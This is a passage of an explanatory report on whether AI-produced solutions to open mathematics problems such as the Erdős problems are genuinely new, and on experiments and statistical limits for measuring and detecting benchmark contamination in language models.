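After a forum participant searched the literature without finding a solution, others asked a specialist, Carl Pomerance. In 2015, he had used Kummer's theorem to show that, for each fixed k, the number n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost every n. The new result needs k to grow with n and has a more complicated divisor, so the 2015 paper doesn't contain it. But Pomerance replied that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his argument and adding a lemma, which was identical to one in the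 AI proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* reports that he then wrote up his extension, and that his result was very similar to the AI's.

The specialist therefore provided information that the search had missed. No earlier solution was known, but a published method came close to one. Barreto himself, one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the AI solutions to this problem and to the related problems 401 and 729 closely follow earlier human arguments. For problem 205, GPT-5.2 Pro's solution resembled a rough argument that someone had posted on the problem's discussion page, so a website that lists a problem as open can still contain much of what a solver needs.

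### The community record

Terence Tao started a public wiki page that tracks what AI systems have contributed to the Erdős problems. It sorts their solutions by what people know about earlier work. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, give counts in a survey that runs to 20 October 2026:

| Category | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| No comparable literature found | 60 |
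| Comparable literature found afterwards | 25 |
| Comparable literature known beforehand | 38 |

About 85 solutions had no known precedent when they appeared, but people later found precedents for 25 of them, or 29%. That share could grow, because people have had the least time to search for precedents for the most recent solutions. Feng and colleagues therefore call their own count of new results an upper bound. They suspect that mathematicians found all of these results years ago but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

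The 29% doesn't mean that models copied 25 solutions. A comparable paper may prove the result in another way, and the model may never have trained on it. The figure also applies mainly to obscure problems and is weak evidence about a famous conjecture that specialists have studied for decades.

### New results and old methods

Whether anyone had solved a problem before and whether the solution uses new ideas are separate questions. Four Erdős problems illustrate the possible combinations:

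| Problem | Earlier solution | Method of the AI solution |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | Found afterwards | A simple counterexample to what is nearly a known contest problem |
| 281 | Found afterwards | Different from the earlier proofs |
| 728 | None found | Close to Pomerance's 2015 paper |
| 1051 | None found | No obvious human model, though it uses a classical idea |

The model's solution to problem 281 is better evidence of independent work than its solution to problem 728, even though only problem 728 still counts as newly solved. A known solution matters less if the model clearly solved the problem differently, and a problem with no known solution is a weaker test if the model needed only to extend a published argument.

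In principle, one could measure how much Pomerance's paper helped by training the same model without it. But other papers, textbooks and forum posts teach similar techniques. Removing all of those would test whether the model could do number theory without having learned any, which human mathematicians don't have to do either. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to a known method may be enough to solve even a famous problem. Experts can take a long time to decide whether such a change counts as a significant idea.

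Some solutions clearly differ from earlier work. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that mathematicians had tried to solve for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability. A language model took a different approach and found a proof less than a page long. The failed attempts are useful evidence because they show which approach the model would have taken if it had followed the literature.

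### Counting the failures

A list of AI successes doesn't show how often AI succeeds, because people announce successes but not failures. Tao made this point in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) identified 1,712 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 whose authors disclosed a substantive contribution from AI. These preprints yielded 717 records of named open problems, of which 71% were fully resolved, according to the preprints' authors. Mathematicians seldom write papers about problems on which they made no progress, so the 71% isn't a success rate. In Google's review, which counted every attempt, the rate of apparently new solutions was 4 in 700, or 0.6%.

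A developer that tries thousands of obscure problems will probably include some with forgotten solutions, and its model is most likely to succeed on those. Ten announced solutions are therefore much stronger evidence that the model solved the problems itself if they came from ten attempts on problems chosen in advance than if they are the best ten from 4,000 attempts.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, so that failures would count. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site, selecting conjectures that seemed especially interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received a lot of attention for decades, so a forgotten solution is less likely than for the obscure problems in Google's review.

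To solve a task, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly the given statement and assumes nothing extra. The model works without internet access or human help, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

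A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The researchers also tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which all resolved none.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but the researchers left this result out of the score because the attempt cost $405, which was over budget. The model was able to overspend because the researchers did not yet know its prices and had set its budget using those of a cheaper model.

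If each attempt has the same chance of success, 2 successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 0.4% and 10%, and 0 in 68 with a rate of up to about 5%.

The researchers then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures. One of these, the disproof that cost $405, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured around 1931 that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like.

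Repeated attempts also gave some evidence about copying. The model resolved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, and Bloom's first impression was that each set of solutions contained three distinct arguments. For problem 126, the three arguments prove results of different strengths. A model that had memorized one hidden solution would be more likely to repeat it. The model's two disproofs of Erdős's 1931 conjecture are essentially the same, but that doesn't imply recall, since a model may find the same argument twice.

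The zeros are almost no evidence for or against contamination, because a model will fail a problem that is beyond it whether it has learned thousands of leaked test answers or none. They also don't show that the four models' high scores on older benchmarks came from leaks, because these conjectures are far harder than the old test problems. A model may fail even after finding a correct argument if it runs out of money while writing the argument in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard theorems that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. A conjecture may also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

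On other sets of open problems, a model can also fail because the required answer does not exist. HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems require something that a program can check, such as a graph, a polynomial or a formula, which makes grading easy. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the makers of FrontierMath: Open Problems estimate that no such object exists for 10–40% of their problems.

Any set of open problems shrinks over time. Epoch AI (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, with or without AI. All of those solutions came after June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had tested. Anyone testing a later model will have to leave out the conjectures solved before its cutoff.

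### The famous problems of 2026

The label "open" is more reliable for a famous problem than for an obscure one, which may be listed as open because one mathematician searched the internet and found no solution. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this case with the many obscure Erdős problems that AI had solved, because the conjecture was famous and mathematicians had written numerous papers on it. Anyone who had disproved it earlier would have had strong reasons to publish, and many specialists would have noticed. The model is therefore very unlikely to have copied a disproof, regardless of how many other problems OpenAI tried.

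The same reasoning applies to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a map given by polynomials can be reversed. In July, Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. A counterexample like this is easy to check, so anyone who had found it earlier would probably have confirmed it and published it.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is harder to judge as a whole because it covers so many problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, or about 6% of all those attempted. By 10 October, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The company had repaired 14 proofs and withdrawn three, which Jiang and colleagues trace to a shared sign error. Lean proofs protect against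 such errors, but they can't reveal an earlier solution.

The release includes 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. None of these is likely to have a forgotten solution. Each result on a less prominent problem needs its own literature search, and the record on Erdős problems suggests that some searches will find an earlier solution. The 29% from that record can't be used to predict how many, because OpenAI chose its problems differently. Outsiders can also learn little from the model's working, because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the reasoning.

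One October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, holds that every zero except some well-understood ones has real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of that region. The result is almost certainly new, because many other theorems depend on results of this kind and mathematicians would have noticed an earlier proof. Leech and colleagues report that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular prime factors, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together.

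## Measuring how much a leaked solution raises the score

Open problems show what a model can do when it has no solution to copy. But most published scores come from older problems whose solutions are online, so people who use those scores need to know how many points leaked solutions added. Researchers can measure this exposure effect by training two models that are identical except that one has the test in its training data, then comparing their scores. They can also vary the number of copies to find out how large a leak has to be to raise the score noticeably.

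### Planting the MATH test

Schaeffer and colleagues ran this experiment with the 5,000 competition problems in MATH's test set and their worked solutions. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text that included from zero to 3,162 copies of the test set. The copies replaced ordinary text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

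Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test solved hardly any problems, about the same as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. That is a very large leak, since 100 copies come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's.

The models' token probabilities changed much sooner than their scores. The researchers measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token of the correct solutions, and fitted a curve to show how it falls as the amount of computation C grows:

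loss = E + B / C^α

E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. It was 3.59 for models that had never seen the test, and almost every model that had seen even one copy had a lower loss than that. Five small models are a weak basis for extrapolating to unlimited training. Still, the result suggests that a probe based on probabilities could flag a leak that added nothing to the score.

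### What weakened the effect

Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the leak. When the researchers trained models on up to 16 times as much text, the loss on MATH fell for models that had seen few leaked copies and rose for models that had seen many.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similar effect. It lowered the loss on the test for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it and raised the loss for models that had seen more. Yet it usually lowered the loss on altered problems that the models had never seen. The heavily contaminated models were apparently learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorized. A score that falls after fine-tuning can therefore be a sign that the earlier score was inflated.

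Sampling temperature also affected scores. At temperature 0, a model always writes the most probable next token, and higher temperatures make it choose less probable ones more often. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the already tiny scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

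Long solutions suffered most because a model that is reciting can go wrong at any token. If it had a 99% chance of writing each memorized token correctly, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, the next token usually becomes easier to predict as the solution goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as:

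lossₜ = E + A / t^α

E is the loss that remains however much of the solution the model has already written. If E is above zero, the chance of a complete recitation shrinks exponentially with the solution's length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so the model can recite even very long solutions. Raising the temperature acts like lowering α.

The researchers suggest varying the temperature as a test for contamination. But their models had almost no mathematical ability, so the experiment doesn't show how much a high temperature would lower the score of a model that was actually solving the problems.

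For the same reason, they doubt that their numbers apply to the leading models. In a much larger model, a leak would interact with real reasoning ability in ways that a model of 344 million parameters can't show. A model that already solves 95% of a test can gain at most 5 points from a leak. But it might need only a faint memory of the key step to solve a problem it would otherwise miss, and forming that memory could take far fewer than 100 copies. The experiment also covered only one benchmark, one type of model and one mixture of web text.

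### Multiple-choice tests need fewer copies

A model can gain on a multiple-choice test without reciting anything, because it only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in training data. To save computation, they tested several levels of repetition in the same model, showing it some questions 4 times, others 12 times or more, and 10,000 not at all. This works only if seeing one question doesn't help with another, so they first removed near-duplicates. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount a common rule recommends.

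| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, also found a bigger gain for the larger model when they tested translation. They planted ten copies of test sentences with their translations late in training and measured BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. The score rose by an average of 3.4 points across 13 language pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 8.0 for one with 8 billion. Planting only the original sentences or only the translations made almost no difference.

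### Forgetting

Larger models gain more from the same number of copies of a leaked solution, but developers also train them on more text, which reduces the gain. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the recommended amount of text, 12 copies raised its score by 18 points. At 15 times the recommended amount, they could no longer detect any gain.

The model had forgotten the questions. In another run, the researchers planted all the copies early and then continued training on clean text. Eventually, even questions planted 144 times gave no advantage. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, part of the advantage remained, so forgetting required new text.

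They then tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built *Hubble*, a set of models for experiments of this kind. They trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair were identical except that one was also trained on planted texts, including test questions. The researchers chose at random whether each question appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. A single copy raised accuracy on some benchmarks in models trained on 100 billion tokens. Copies had less effect in models trained on 500 billion.

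How well a 1-billion-parameter model remembered the planted texts also depended on when it received them. A model that received them only in the first quarter of training did not remember them at the end. One that received them in the last quarter remembered more than one that received them throughout.

The number of copies on the web is a poor guide to how much a leaked solution raises a model's score. A model trained on trillions of tokens may well retain nothing from a page it saw once near the start of training. A leak in post-training, like the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, is more worrying because little training follows it.

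### LeakScale

On ordinary problems, a model's score reflects both what it learned from the leak and what it could already do. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this by using tasks that can't be solved without the leaked information. Each task is a database query or a short Python program with one missing value and four options. The task also shows a code, and a private list gives the correct value for that code. Nothing in the task itself reveals the value, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, and its expected score is 25%.

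Singh randomly split the tasks into halves A and B and trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters that modify an existing model. One adapter trained on the answers to half A and the other on the answers to half B. Each answer appeared in two formats, 32 times each. Every task thus had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not. The estimated effect is the average difference between them over N tasks:

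effect = (1/N) Σ (score of the adapter that saw the answer − score of the other adapter)

This comparison can't confuse a leak with an easy task, because each task is compared with itself.

| Model and tasks | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8–3.7) |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7–8.7) |
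| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9–11.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0–5.6) |

The estimate assumes that the two adapters differ only in which answers they were trained on. Singh gave them equal amounts of training but trained each only once, so the ranges don't include random variation between training runs. Training on one half's answers may also have affected performance on the other half.

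The effect sizes are weak evidence about natural leaks. Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength, with a different setting for each of the four combinations, and other settings could have given larger or smaller effects. The tasks also test whether a model can recall a fact it has learned, whereas a leaked proof might help with reasoning the model could partly do itself.

The effect remained when Singh reworded the tasks, and about two thirds of it remained when he also changed the names of tables or data fields. The reworded tasks still showed the same codes, which makes this result less surprising.

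### How much survives rewording

Tests that compare old problems with new wordings depend on whether a leak also helps with the reworded problems. The MATH experiment found no such help, but *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) found a lot. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four existing models on the original wording of 100 problems from GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, and repeated the training four times for each model. Compared with problems they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen.

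A test that subtracts the score on reworded problems from the score on the originals would detect only the remaining 6 points and miss an estimated 76% of the effect (95% range: 50% to 113%). The models in this experiment could already do some arithmetic and had been fine-tuned on the problems, whereas the MATH models were trained from scratch and could do almost no arithmetic. These factors probably explain much of the difference in results, though no experiment has varied them one at a time.

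Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show a second way that reworded problems can mislead. They reanalysed the deliberately contaminated models from the ConStat study. Models trained on the original test scored 18.7 points higher on it than on a reworded version, after correction for the difference in difficulty. Models trained on the reworded version scored 9.1 points lower on the original, so this comparison made them look uncontaminated. The leak showed up as a 33.4-point gap when their scores on the reworded problems were compared with their scores on entirely new ones.

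### Leaked problems in real training data

*Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025), a thesis from TU Wien, used leaks that happened by accident, unlike the experiments above. Its dataset, MathCONTA, has 50 problems whose solutions appear in OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, and 50 that Mathis believed were new. He took the new ones from German textbooks that are not online and from posts published after 2024, or wrote them himself. The two halves have the same mix of word problems, forum questions and problems from two American contests, the AMC 8 and the AIME.

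Four open models that had trained on OpenWebMath solved 28% of the leaked problems and 20% of the new ones. Each scored 6 to 12 points higher on the leaked problems, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Mathis concludes that leaks are unlikely to be the main reason for recent progress in mathematics. His result is consistent with that, but also with leaks having a large effect. With 50 problems in each half, a model that solves 36% of one and 30% of the other has a gap of 6 points with a standard error of about 9, so the true gap could be from −12 to 24 points. Reliably detecting a gap of 8 points would take roughly 440 problems in each half.

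The hardest problems are more informative. The four models solved none of the AIME problems and 1% of the forum questions, even though half of the solutions were in their training data. This fits the planting experiments, in which a few copies in a large collection barely helped a model write out a long solution.

### Why leaked and clean problems are hard to compare

Even with thousands of problems, the score gap between leaked and clean ones would not equal the effect of exposure, because problems don't leak at random. People copy famous problems more often and also write more about related ones, which makes the famous problems easier even for a model that has never seen their solutions. Easy exercises also appear on more websites than hard ones.

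Suppose a test has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones, and that without any leak a model would solve 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for a score of 50%. Now suppose 30 of the easy problems leaked, but the leak didn't change which problems the model solved. The model solves 24 of the 30 leaked problems (80%) but only 26 of the other 70 (37%). The gap is 43 points, although the exposure effect is zero.

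If 30 hard problems leaked instead and the model now solved all of them, its score would be 74%. Dropping the leaked problems would lower the score only to 63%, because most of the problems left would be easy. Without the leak, it would still have been 50%.

Matching problems by category, as Mathis did, removes some of this bias, but it can't remove differences in fame or style, especially when one person wrote or translated many of the clean problems.

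Comparing models instead of problems has a similar flaw, because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the test. When Xiao and Cheng grouped 69 models by whether they were released before or after GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure was positive with one way of averaging and negative with another.

### Correcting a score with planted items

A developer can avoid this problem by choosing at random which items leak. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers add some test items to the training data, record how many copies they added, and keep other items out. They can then measure how a probe such as Min-K%, which uses a text's least probable tokens, responds to the items they leaked, and use this to convert the probe's result for any other item into a probability that it leaked.

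For item i, let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Let cᵢ be the estimated probability that the item leaked, and pᵢ the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without a leak. The researchers estimate pᵢ from how well another language model does on the item. They compare four estimates of the clean score on a test of n items:

| Estimate | Formula | What it assumes |
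|---|---|---|
| No correction | (1/n) Σ yᵢ | Leaks did not change the answers. |
| Down-weighting | Σ (1 − cᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − cᵢ) | Leaked items are as hard as the others. |
| Prediction | (1/n) Σ pᵢ | The predictions pᵢ are accurate on average. |
| Combined | (1/n) Σ [cᵢpᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)yᵢ] | Both cᵢ and pᵢ are reasonably accurate. |

The combined estimate keeps the model's actual answer where a leak is unlikely and uses the prediction where a leak is likely. In the example with 30 leaked hard problems, perfect estimates would replace the 30 correct answers with 30 × 0.2 = 6. Adding the 44 other correct answers gives the true score of 50%.

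The researchers checked these estimates with the *Hubble* pairs, because the clean model in each pair shows the score without the leak. They repeatedly drew sets of 500 MMLU exam questions, and 30% of each set had leaked. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) in points. In the last two columns, each leaked question had 64 or 256 copies.

| Estimate | Random leak, 1 copy | Random leak, 16 copies | Random leak, 64 or 256 copies | Easy questions leaked | Hard questions leaked |
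|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Down-weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Prediction | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The combined estimate worked very well when heavily copied questions leaked at random. When only easy questions leaked, every correction made the score less accurate, because the model would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway. When only hard questions leaked, all the estimates were off by more than 10 points. A developer who doesn't know which kind of question leaked can't be sure a correction will help.

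An older method, ConTAM, needs no planted items. It flags items that overlap with the training data and sets the overlap threshold according to how much the flagged items seem to have raised the score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) used it to argue that leaks may matter much more than developers report. But when Wei, Li and colleagues tested a version of this rule on single-copy leaks, its estimate was off by 7.4 points, four times the error of making no correction. Choosing the threshold that gives the largest apparent gain probably exaggerates the gain.

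Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the probe, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked about as well as test questions, but predicting the model's answers took several hundred clean items. The tests covered only exact copies, so they don't show how well the method corrects for reworded solutions. They also counted any general improvement from the leak as real ability. The main limitation is that someone has to plant the items before or during training, so outsiders can't use the method on a finished model unless its developer planted items and published the list.

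## Why outsiders cannot prove that a solution was absent

An outsider can sometimes prove from a single output that a solution was in a model's training data, if the model reproduces a long passage of the published proof, including its misprints. But no single output can prove that the solution was absent, because it could have appeared in any document the developer used, in any language or equivalent wording, and outsiders can seldom read those documents. When Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public ranking in October 2024, none of the developers had disclosed the training data.

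"Absent" is also hard to define. Most researchers treat a text as absent if the training data shares no run of a certain number of words with it. In the retraining experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a model retrained without exact copies of the texts could still complete about 40% of them, partly because near-copies and shorter fragments remained. A stricter filter reduced this to about 1%. The researchers then built fine-tuning sets from which a chosen text was absent by the usual definition, for example by using many short, overlapping fragments of it. A model trained on these sets still learned to write the text word for word.

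### The missing comparison model

In membership inference, the tester computes a score, such as the probability the model assigns to the text, and flags the text if the score is high enough. To interpret a flag, the tester needs the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = probability that the same model, trained without the text, would also be flagged

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can measure this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and they couldn't afford the computation. The paper is about copyright lawsuits, but the argument applies equally to leaked solutions.

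Researchers have tried three substitutes for the missing model, and Zhang and colleagues find problems with each:

- **Texts published after the training cutoff.** The model can't have trained on them, but they differ from older texts in topic and style. The text in question may also be unusual. Suppose half of all models that never trained on it would give it a suspicious score by chance, while no other unseen text ever gets one. The true false-positive rate is 50%, but a check on the other texts would put it at zero.
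- **Texts from just before and just after the cutoff.** These are more alike, but the comparison covers only a narrow window. The stated cutoff may be wrong, or the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, in which case the model trained on neither group.
- **Unpublished drafts of the same text.** The final version is usually more polished, so a model may assign it a higher probability anyway. Publication also changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still find the published text more probable than a version about Leo Osborne.

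The Harry Potter problem has a counterpart in mathematics. Once someone publishes a proof, others explain it in lecture notes, reviews and forum posts, and a model may have learned the idea from those without training on the paper. Flagging the paper would then be a false alarm for a copyright owner, but correct for someone who wants to know whether the model had seen the solution.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound. The first is a random marker string, because the number of strings the author could have drawn determines the false-positive rate. The second is a watermark, a slight, secret bias in the choice of words that shows up in the output of a model trained on the text. The third is word-for-word recitation of a long, unpredictable passage. All three can show only that a text was in the training data. The order test has the same limit, although its false-positive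 rate is known when its assumptions hold.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built the missing comparison models for a small-scale test. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of collections of web text. To test whether a model had seen a text, they compared its result on that text with the results of 128 other models, only some of which had trained on it. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

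When each model saw each text once, as is common in pre-training, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Using 256 comparison models instead of 128 made almost no difference. In another test, showing each text twice raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The lack of comparison models is therefore only part of the problem, because a text seen once often leaves too faint a trace to detect even with them.

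### Separating exposure from date and topic

A detector can also seem to work because the seen and unseen texts differ in some other way. Arunkumar and Gangadharan (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, studied models' knowledge of statements and minutes from the US central bank's policy committee between 2000 and 2026. Membership scores varied with a document's era and type, not with whether a model had seen it. The researchers could tell this because they had exact counts from an open collection of training data.

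Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a test set that controls for such differences. It uses OLMo 2, an earlier model in the series that includes Olmo 3, and covers nine kinds of text from all stages of its training. They built it as follows:

1. Take candidate unseen texts from the same sources as the training data.
2. Discard any candidate if at least 20% of its 13-token runs appear in the training data.
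3. Choose seen texts that match the remaining candidates in length and vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality.
4. Check the match with a simple classifier that sees only the words of each text and has no access to the model. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text, so the words alone gave almost nothing away.

On these matched texts, the best of 15 detectors had an average AUC of 0.68, and the average detector had 0.58. The best detector, also among the simplest, compares the probability the model assigns to a text with the text's compressed size, to adjust for repetitive writing. Three detectors trained on labelled examples did no better.

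When the researchers then chose the seen texts without matching them, the detectors' AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of a plain probability measure rose by 0.29, while that of the compression-based detector fell by 0.31. A good result on unmatched texts therefore does not show how well a detector finds leaks.

The better detectors had an average AUC of 0.86 on exercises from GSM8K and sets of worked solutions based on GSM8K and MATH, compared with 0.59 on everything else. But they averaged only 0.57 on mathematical web pages and 0.61 on questions and answers from a mathematics forum. Membership inference may therefore work fairly well for a leaked set of school exercises but badly for the kind of page where someone is likely to have posted a forgotten proof.

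The researchers also had to leave out preprints from one large server and a collection of mathematical proofs and code. They could search all of the training data, but none of the candidate unseen texts from these two sources passed the overlap filter.

### When a leak leaves no trace

Matched texts don't help if training leaves nothing for the detector to measure. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) leaked test problems to two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on written solutions to 64 problems from MATH-500. They trained the other by reinforcement learning on 640 problems that included the same 64, with a reward for a correct final answer and a small one for the right answer format. Another 64 problems were the unseen group.

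| | AUC of two probability-based detectors |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 and 0.49 |
| After two passes of fine-tuning | 0.91 and 0.92 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.49 and 0.50 |

After reinforcement learning, the detectors still did no better than guessing, but the leak seems to have affected the scores. Before training, the model's accuracy was 14.1% on the leaked problems and 13.2% on the unseen ones. Afterwards, it was 17.0% and 8.8%. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the 95% range for the final gap runs from about 1 to 16 points, and most of the gap came from the model getting worse on the unseen problems. The detectors' failure is easier to explain, because the reward never depended on the wording of the published solutions.

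### How many items an audit needs

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) works out how much an audit of a whole benchmark can detect. It cites a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues in which only 201 of 335 audits reached the correct result. When an audit finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the audit may have been too weak, and most methods don't show which.

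The limit depends on three quantities: α, the share of the benchmark that leaked; m, the number of items checked; and ρ, which measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items. If r is how many times likelier a result is for a seen item than for an unseen one, then

ρ² = average of (r − 1)² over the results for unseen items

For a probe that simply flags an item or doesn't, this becomes

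ρ = (s − f) / √(f(1 − f))

where s is the probe's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate per item. Take a detector with an AUC of 0.68, like the best one in OLMo-Detect, and suppose that its scores for seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width. If the tester sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of unseen items, it will flag only about 16% of seen ones. Then ρ is about 0.5.

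Shihab and colleagues prove that if an audit falsely reports a leak with probability τ, its chance of detecting a real one is at most

τ + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

Suppose 5% of the benchmark leaked and the tester checks 100 items, with τ = 5% and ρ = 0.5. The tester has at most about an 18% chance of detecting the leak, however they combine the flags. To have an 80% chance, they would need roughly 10,000 items, which is more than most benchmarks have. If half as much of the benchmark had leaked, they would need four times as many items for the same chance.

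If the model behaves identically on seen and unseen items, ρ is zero and no number of items is enough. If seen items sometimes produce a result that unseen items never do, ρ is infinite and one such result shows that the model had seen the item. A model that recites a passage with its misprints comes close to this second case.

The limit depends on two strong assumptions. First, the tester must know how this particular model behaves on seen and unseen items, which requires examples of both that are alike in every other way. Second, training on some items must not change the model's behaviour on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues' murder mysteries violated the second assumption, because training on half of them raised scores just as much on the other half.

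When suitable items are available, Shihab and colleagues recommend a calibrated audit, which measures its own chance of success before it begins:

1. Divide the known seen and unseen items into three groups, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. Use one group to choose a probe and decide which direction counts as suspicious.
3. Use another group to measure how well the probe separates seen from unseen items. Simulate the planned audit with those results to find how many items it needs.
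4. Check that a classifier that sees only the text can't tell the two kinds of item apart, and that the probe's scores for unseen items don't shift between training runs.
5. Run the audit on fresh items. If it finds nothing, report how large a leak it could have detected.

They tried this on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which they had trained further on known texts. In nine cases that passed the text-only check, they used a standard formula to calculate how many items would give an 80% chance of detection. The actual chance was lower in every case, ranging from 1% to 74%. The number of items recommended by the simulation gave a 79% to 92% chance in eight of the cases. The simulation produced no recommendation in the ninth, where the formula's number gave a 1% chance.

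They also derived a guaranteed minimum for the leaked share that requires fewer assumptions. With 512 items, this minimum never rose above zero. Certifying a leak of 10–20% would take about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group. A minimum of zero also doesn't mean that nothing leaked.

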